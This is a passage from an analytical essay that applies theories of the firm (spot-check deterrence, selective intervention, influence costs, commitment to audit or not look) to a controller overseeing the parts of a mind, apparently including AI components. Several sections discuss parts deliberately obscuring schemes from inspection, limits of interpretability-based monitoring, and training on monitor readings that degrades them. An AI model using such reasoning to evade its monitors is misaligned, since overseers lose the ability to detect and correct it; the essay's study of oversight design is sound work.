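i ≥ g/(u(g + F))

With g = 1 and F = 9, a controller that understands what it sees in only a quarter of its inspections has to inspect 40% of its parts instead of 10%. Anthropic's tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts in 2025. If the controller understands fewer than a tenth of its inspections, no rate of inspection is enough, because even inspecting every part gives a chance of detection below 10%.

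The relevant u is the one for the misconduct a part would actually choose. A controller might understand 25% of its inspections on average, but only 5% when a part has deliberately obscured its scheme. A part that knew this would obscure its scheme, and even inspecting every part would not deter it unless F were at least 19.

False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a part that behaves well can still be penalised. If the controller penalises 5% of the innocent parts it inspects and still catches 25% of the guilty ones, the share it has to inspect rises from 40% to 49%. A harsher penalty would reduce that share, but wrongly accused parts would receive it too.

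The controller may not be able to make F very large. It can deny a part computing time, retrain it or delete it, but these penalties deter only a part that cares about them. A copy that will be deleted when its task ends has little to lose near the end. Bohren and Kravitz describe a similar difficulty for firms that hire strangers online for single tasks. The firm and the worker have no past or future together, so the worker's reputation gives the firm little protection. Bohren and Kravitz think traditional theory gives such firms limited guidance.

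Not everyone responds to checks as the formula assumes. The Innovation Growth Lab summarises a field experiment, published by Daniel Nagin and colleagues in 2002, that varied how closely an employer monitored its staff. Many employees behaved like "rational cheaters", as the formula predicts. But a substantial proportion didn't respond to changes in the monitoring rate, and whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated them in general. The parts of a mind may vary as much, so a controller would have to test whether its parts respond to the threat of inspection.

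Spot checks also work as a deterrent only if the parts expect them to continue, so it matters whether a controller can commit to making them.

### Deterring misconduct and using local knowledge

Where spot checks work, they solve a problem of conflicting aims. The parts behave better when they know the controller might inspect them, so 100 inspections can influence all 1,000 parts. The controller doesn't need the information it reads, and ideally it finds nothing wrong.

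Local knowledge is different because the controller has to use the content. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 parts each hold information that would improve a decision elsewhere, and the controller doesn't know which 50. If it inspects 100 parts at random, it finds about five of the 50. If it understands only a quarter of what it inspects, it finds one or two. The threat of inspection doesn't help it find the rest.

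Some facts are useful only in combination. One part may have information that a machine will be free tonight, while another has a job that would fit on it. If the controller reads a tenth of the parts at random, it has about a 1% chance of reading both. Coordination, which is the main reason to have a controller, often depends on combining such facts.

The two problems also respond differently to extra effort. With g = 1 and F = 9, raising the chance of detection from 9% to 10% can change the behaviour of every part that follows the formula, and raising it further gains nothing. But the controller keeps finding more useful facts as it reads more parts, and the number of useful pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of parts it reads.

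Spot checks can still help a controller gather local knowledge indirectly, by making parts report honestly. Townsend's investor relies on the firm's account of its earnings and checks only to keep that account truthful. A controller could likewise ask every part to report anything useful and penalise those that conceal something. Read access makes this rule fairer than it would be in a firm, because the controller may be able to see whether a part knew an unreported fact or overlooked it.

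But the controller then relies on reports again and has to process them. If a part doesn't realise that a fact matters to others, a penalty for concealment won't make it report the fact. A penalty for every omission would lead it to report everything, which would use up the attention that the reports were supposed to save. Loyal parts would also report honestly without any checks, so spot checks can at best make a controller as well informed as one whose parts already share its aims.

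### Buying more attention

Reading everything can be worthwhile even if it only moves the bottleneck. Adding computers at the centre doesn't reveal what the parts hide. A firm can sometimes pay people to be honest, but it then gives up part of what the information is worth. If the parts hide nothing, the controller is instead short of computing power, which it can buy.

*Choice at Finite Capacity* gives a decision-maker two budgets, one for wealth and one for its rate of information processing, each with its own price. The controller in the earlier example has ten decisions to make, and let each correct one be worth 1. If its parts conceal everything relevant, it gets five right however much computation it uses. With read access, it can buy bits of attention until the price of another bit exceeds the value it adds.

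| Price of a bit | Bits bought | Correct decisions | Value after paying for the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.99 | 9.0 |

A controller that knew everything with no charge for attention would score 10, so concealment lowers this one's score by 5. Read access recovers about half of that loss at the higher charge and four fifths at the lower one. The remaining loss is still a cost of integration, but secrecy no longer causes it. It comes mostly from the charge for attention, and partly from mistakes that would lower the score more to prevent than to allow.

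Attention has become less of a constraint for AI models, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several technical reasons. Models can take in more text at once, newer methods produce each answer faster, and some models activate only the components that a problem needs. Retrieval systems look up relevant passages in very large collections, so a model doesn't have to read everything. Retrieval could save a controller a great deal of reading, but it needs a query, and a controller that doesn't suspect a problem may never make one.

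Moving the bottleneck brings much less benefit if the parts already share the controller's aims, because they would have reported honestly anyway. Money also buys some kinds of attention better than others. More processors can't bring aggregation delay below its minimum, and if the parts also get faster, the controller has more to read. Extra processors may not help the controller understand what it reads, either. If it understands only a quarter of its inspections because it lacks the right concepts, four times as many processors will let it inspect four times as many parts, but it will still understand only a quarter of those inspections. In the spot-check example, that raises its inspection rate from 10% to the 40% it needs. If it understands only one inspection in twenty, it could buy enough processors to inspect every part and still not deter any of them.

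## Would costs remain if the controller could use everything it read?

More processors don't help a controller that can't understand its parts. But suppose a controller understands every state it reads and instantly works out everything that follows from it. It would have no aggregation delay, and no part could hide information from it by making that information hard to compute. It still couldn't read what no part has learned yet, and its parts might still have their own aims. Economists have found several costs that can arise even then, mostly because whoever is in charge can't credibly promise how they will use their power.

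### A controller that can still act after making a deal

Foss (2003), in *Cognition and Motivation in the Theory of the Firm*, describes a game in which two players, A and B, know everything about each other and each choose x or y. If both choose x, each gets 2. If both choose y, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If their choices differ, they get nothing. Together they earn 5 from y and only 4 from x, so A would gladly pay B 1.5 to choose y. But if A pays first, B still does better when both choose x. If A promises to pay afterwards, B expects A to keep the money. Even with full information, they therefore earn 1 less than they could unless something enforces the promise.

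In older theories of contracts, an owner offers a contract and then has no further choices. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart changed this in a 1986 model in which the owner also acts after the parties have agreed. Crémer argues that every solution to the selective intervention puzzle relies on this change. A merger gives the owner new actions, or new reasons to act, and the owner can't commit to acting as if the merger hadn't happened. Crémer bases this on a handful of well-known models, so someone may still find a different kind of solution.

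In one of these models, which Michael Riordan published in 1990, better information causes the problem. Suppose a supplier can spend 3 on its machines to lower the cost of filling an order from 15 to 10. An independent supplier with a fixed price of 16 makes the improvement because it keeps the 5 it saves. If the buyer owns the supplier, the buyer sees the lower cost and cuts the price to 11. The supplier's manager would then earn the same margin as before and not recover the 3. The manager foresees this and doesn't invest, so the two units together miss a net gain of 2.

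In *Vertical Integration*, Riordan (2007) summarises how better information reduces costly bargaining but also weakens managers' incentive to invest. Full read access would strengthen both effects.

Riordan's definition of integration also suits minds better than one based on property, since the parts of a mind usually own nothing. According to Crémer, Riordan thinks a buyer has integrated a supplier if it controls the supplier's internal management, even if the supplier owns the machines. Leasing a machine to the supplier is not enough to integrate it.

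### Lobbying a controller that nobody can deceive

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proposed another solution in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990). They use "influence costs" to mean the losses that arise when people try to sway an organisation's decisions for their own benefit. These include the bad decisions that result and the cost of the organisation's efforts to prevent such behaviour.

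Milgrom and Roberts point out that by the time a manager has to decide whether to step in, subordinates have already done things that can't be reversed. Stepping in may then be the best choice, even if the manager has announced a policy of ignoring all lobbying. Subordinates know this, so they have a reason to act beforehand in ways that will make the manager want to step in.

Full read access stops parts from lobbying by exaggeration, but they can still change the facts. Suppose two parts want to run a new sensor, and the controller will choose whichever is better at it. Each practises for four hours, although only one will get the job. If the controller announced that the first part would get it regardless, the second would still practise, because the controller would want to change its mind if the second became better.

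A controller that decides how its parts spend their time could forbid the second part to practise. This would avoid the waste, but the controller would no longer be letting its parts act as if they were independent. It could instead adopt a rigid rule, such as giving each new job to the oldest part. The wrong part would sometimes get the job, but no part would gain by practising for it. *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell, 2013) develops Milgrom and Roberts's argument that rigid practices can be the best response to lobbying, even when they otherwise seem inefficient.

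### Promising to look

Spot checks deter misconduct only if the parts expect the controller to carry them out. In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) studies a buyer who can't commit in advance to auditing a supplier. In an earlier version, part of *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, Khalil (1991) explains that if the threat of an audit stopped all cheating, the audit would cost money and find nothing, so the buyer would rather skip it. The supplier knows this and sometimes cheats.

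Suppose a buyer orders ten units from a supplier whose cost is equally likely to be 1 or 2 per unit. The buyer pays whatever cost the supplier reports, so a low-cost supplier gains 10 by lying. An audit costs 5. If it exposes a lie, the buyer pays only the true cost, saving 10, and collects a fine of 20, which makes the audit worth 30.

A low-cost supplier does equally well by lying or being honest if the buyer audits a third of all high reports. An audit is just worth its cost to the buyer if one high report in six is false, which happens when low-cost suppliers lie 20% of the time. At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, so some lying persists.

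The buyer can reduce lying only by giving itself a stronger reason to audit. If it orders 12 units from suppliers that report a high cost, exposing a lie is worth 32 to the buyer. Low-cost suppliers then lie about 19% of the time, and the buyer audits 37.5% of high reports. Khalil finds that under the best contract, the buyer likewise orders more from high-cost suppliers than it would if it knew their costs, and audits more often than it would if it could commit to audits.

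A controller with unlimited capacity doesn't have this problem, because it has no reason not to audit and so doesn't have to promise that it will. If an audit costs 0.5 instead of 5, low-cost suppliers with an order of ten units lie less than 2% of the time, and if audits are free they never lie.

### Promising not to look

Even free access to information can have a cost. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows that when information about an agent's performance becomes cheaper, a principal may find it harder to commit to threats. The agent then has less reason to work hard, and the principal can be worse off.

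A simplified version of the argument leaves out the contracts and renegotiation in Crémer's model. Suppose half of agents are able. An able agent succeeds 50% of the time without effort and 90% of the time with effort, which costs the agent 3. Other agents succeed 30% of the time whatever they do. Keeping the post is worth 10 to any agent.

First suppose that the controller sees only whether the agent succeeded. If able agents make an effort, an agent that fails has only a 12.5% chance of being able, while a replacement has a 50% chance. The controller therefore wants to dismiss agents that fail, and the agents know this. Effort raises an able agent's chance of keeping its post by 40 percentage points. That gain is worth 4 to the agent and the effort costs it 3, so the effort is worth making.

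Now suppose the controller can see which agents are able. When an able agent fails, the controller keeps it, because a replacement might be worse. The agent then has nothing to gain from effort, so it stops trying, and its success rate falls from 90% to 50%. If each success is worth 20 to the controller, it loses an average of 8 per able agent. The controller also benefits, because it no longer dismisses able agents who were unlucky or keeps others who were lucky.

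Seeing the agent's effort doesn't solve the problem. The controller may wish it had threatened to dismiss idle agents, but carrying out the threat would mean giving up an agent it knows to be able. A lighter penalty would work if it neither cost the controller anything nor benefited it. (A controller that profited from fines would have a reason to fine hard-working agents too.)

This argument seems to conflict with Bengt Holmström's 1979 finding that more information about an agent never hurts a principal who is trying to motivate effort (recalled in Prat 2005, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*). But Holmström's result assumes that the parties can write binding contracts based on what they observe. If the controller could bind itself to dismiss agents that fail, it could read as much as it liked without harm.

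In the 2010 paper, Crémer observes that a benevolent owner would still face this problem, though some economists blame it on owners who abuse their authority. In the example, the controller weakens the agent's incentives by sparing it a punishment.

In *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, Crémer (2009) finds that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen agents' incentive to reveal what they know. That matters less here, because a controller with full read access doesn't need its parts to reveal anything.

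### Being too busy to interfere

Managers who can't promise not to interfere may still be too busy to interfere. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate looks for a good project and recommends one. If his superior knows enough about the options, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise, she approves his recommendation. The more often she knows enough to overrule him, the less effort he puts into looking.

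They find that it is always best for a firm to overload its managers, giving each one more people to supervise than would be best if those people's behaviour were fixed. Overload makes it believable that a manager won't interfere. A promise to play golf instead wouldn't be believable, because her subordinates would expect her to come back to work whenever it suited her. A controller with unlimited capacity can't be overloaded, so it can't use overload to commit to leaving its parts alone.

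This matters only if the controller needs its parts' initiative. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior who is already very well informed should keep control, because subordinates' initiative then matters little. But read access gives a controller only what its parts have already found, and their willingness to look may depend on how the controller uses what they find.

In a variation on the model, a part chooses a search intensity *e* between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of finding a set of good projects. Searching costs the part 10*e*². Its favourite project is worth 10 to it and an average of 60 to the controller. The controller's favourite is worth 100 to the controller and an average of 4 to the part. If the part expects to get its way, it chooses *e* = 0.5, and the controller gets an average of 30. If it expects the controller to read its findings and overrule it, it chooses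 *e* = 0.2, and the controller gets an average of only 20. Yet once the part has found the projects, the controller gains an average of 40 by overruling it.

A controller that deals with many parts over a long time could also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient superior can do this because overruling one subordinate over something minor would discourage all the later ones.

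Frequent intervention doesn't always do harm. *More on Selective Intervention* describes a study of 528 subunits of a European financial services firm, grouped into 48 functions such as IT and personnel. Subunits were better at putting strategies into practice in functions where staff thought headquarters intervened often. The essay suggests that people learn what headquarters cares about when it intervenes frequently. But the study covers only one firm, and it measured how well subunits carried out strategies, not how many good ideas they came up with.

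### Watching the work instead of the result

Prat distinguishes seeing what an agent does from seeing how it turns out. In one example, the agent must choose between two actions, like a forecaster who must predict "storm" or "calm" when both are equally likely. Half the forecasters are able, but neither the forecasters nor their employer knows which. An able forecaster always recognises a coming storm but can only guess before calm weather, and the others always guess.

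If the employer sees the forecasts, every forecaster has a reason to say "storm", because wrongly forecasting calm proves a lack of ability, while wrongly forecasting a storm reveals nothing about ability. If everyone says "storm", the forecasts are right half the time and the employer learns nothing about who is able. If the employer learns only whether each forecast was right, forecasters do best by saying what they think, and their forecasts are right five eighths of the time.

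The employer has trouble committing not to look at a forecast, because once the forecaster has made it honestly, seeing it would help the employer judge the forecaster's ability. Prat shows that the employer tends to gain most from looking afterwards in the cases where it should have promised not to.

Prat mentions that pension funds in the United States did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors watched the pension funds more closely. Those investors often discussed strategy with fund managers, while mutual fund investors mainly looked at yearly returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

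Prat's argument applies less directly to a controller with full read access, because the controller could ignore the forecast and read what the forecaster thinks. The pressure to conform would then apply to the forecaster's thoughts. A forecaster that could influence its own thinking might avoid ideas that would make it look bad, and the controller would have nothing useful to read.

### Hiding information in software

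Programmers have long had reasons, unrelated to anyone's motives, to keep parts of a program from reading each other's internals. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a program that makes an alphabetical index in which each line of a text appears under every word it contains. In one design, each module performed a step of the work and read the lines directly from memory. In the other, a single module stored the lines, and the other modules had to call it to get characters.

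Parnas then considered changing how the program packed characters into memory. This would have required changes to every module in the first design but only one in the second. The second design follows the principle of information hiding. Each module hides a decision that may change and exposes only what the other modules need.

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler compared the barriers around a program's components to property rights, because both let their holders plan without outside interference.

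Reading a part causes problems only when another part relies on what it has read. For example, if one part saves time by taking a number directly from another's memory, the second part can't change how it stores that number without breaking the first.

A controller with unlimited capacity could find every such dependence and, whenever it changed one part, rewrite the others affected. Most of the difficulty that Parnas described therefore comes from limited capacity. Some would remain if a part had to relearn its job from experience, because practice with real cases takes time however fast the controller thinks.

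### Which parts would cause these costs?

The economic models all assume an agent that wants something, anticipates what the principal will do and adjusts its behaviour. A part that only detects edges in an image does none of this, so it wouldn't cause these costs.

Shared aims also remove most of the problem. If the able agent in the simplified version of Crémer's model cared as much about success as the controller does, it would gain 8 and lose 3 by making an effort, so it would make the effort whether or not it risked losing its post.

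The ability to copy parts also helps. The controller spared the able agent because a replacement might have been worse. With a saved copy of an able AI system, it could replace an idle copy with an equally able one and lose only what the idle copy had learned since the save. Its threat to replace idle copies would therefore be believable.

Selection can cause similar costs even if parts can't anticipate anything, much as it led agents in Baum's Hayek machine to exploit loopholes. Suppose all the programs are able, but some work hard and fail in 10% of rounds, while others are idle and fail in 50%. If the controller deletes every program that fails, about 59% of the hard-working programs and 3% of the idle ones survive five rounds. If it spares every program it can see is able, they all survive, and selection no longer favours hard work. A controller that could also see effort could select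 for it by deleting the idle programs.

Selecting or training parts based on what monitoring reveals can change the monitor's readings without changing the behaviour the monitor is supposed to detect, which makes the readings less informative.

### Could a mind bind its own controller?

A mind that can rewrite itself might be able to make promises that a firm can't. It could remove its controller's power to overrule a part, or the controller's access to some of that part's states. The controller would then have to leave the part alone.

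This works only if the controller can't reverse the change. A controller that can rewrite itself once can normally do so again later in order to step in. It would have to give up the ability to change this rule, or leave that ability with someone outside its control.

Parts that respond to incentives must also believe the rule will hold, so they need some read access to the controller. Their capacity would be limited even if the controller's weren't, and no general test can predict how every possible program will behave. But the controller could write the rule in a form that is easy to check.

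The rule must also forbid some interventions that would be worthwhile at the time. A rule that let the controller intervene whenever it expected a net gain would change nothing, because the controller would do that without a rule. Unlike Williamson's owner, who can't foresee every situation, a controller with unlimited capacity could work out in advance when it should hold back.

A mind could also make the controller lose something whenever it intervenes, instead of making intervention impossible. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a superior can reverse a subordinate's project only by giving something up. If the controller loses 30 by intervening and gains 10 in ordinary cases and 100 in serious ones, it intervenes only in the serious ones.

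Other economists have proposed giving some of the principal's power to someone else. In *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989), a government that can't commit to a tax audit policy can do as well as one that can, by letting a manager with separate incentives decide on the audits. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), a mediator receives the agent's report and then chooses a contract at random from several. The principal sees the contract but not the report. A mind could assign similar roles to separate components, but the controller would have to be unable to overrule the manager or read the mediator.

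Not looking can also be dangerous. In the simplified example, a controller that stays ignorant of its agents' abilities gains 8 from each able agent's effort. Suppose its ignorance also prevents it from noticing an agent about to cause damage of 1,000. If the chance of such damage is more than 0.8% per able agent, the controller should keep looking and accept less effort.

Crémer's 2010 paper ends with the selective intervention puzzle in reverse. If two independent firms would gain by merging, they could apparently sign a contract to act as if they had merged, so no merger would ever be necessary. Crémer's answer to both puzzles is that the parties can't commit themselves to copying the other arrangement. If they could make that commitment, a unified mind and a set of independent parts could each do everything the other could.
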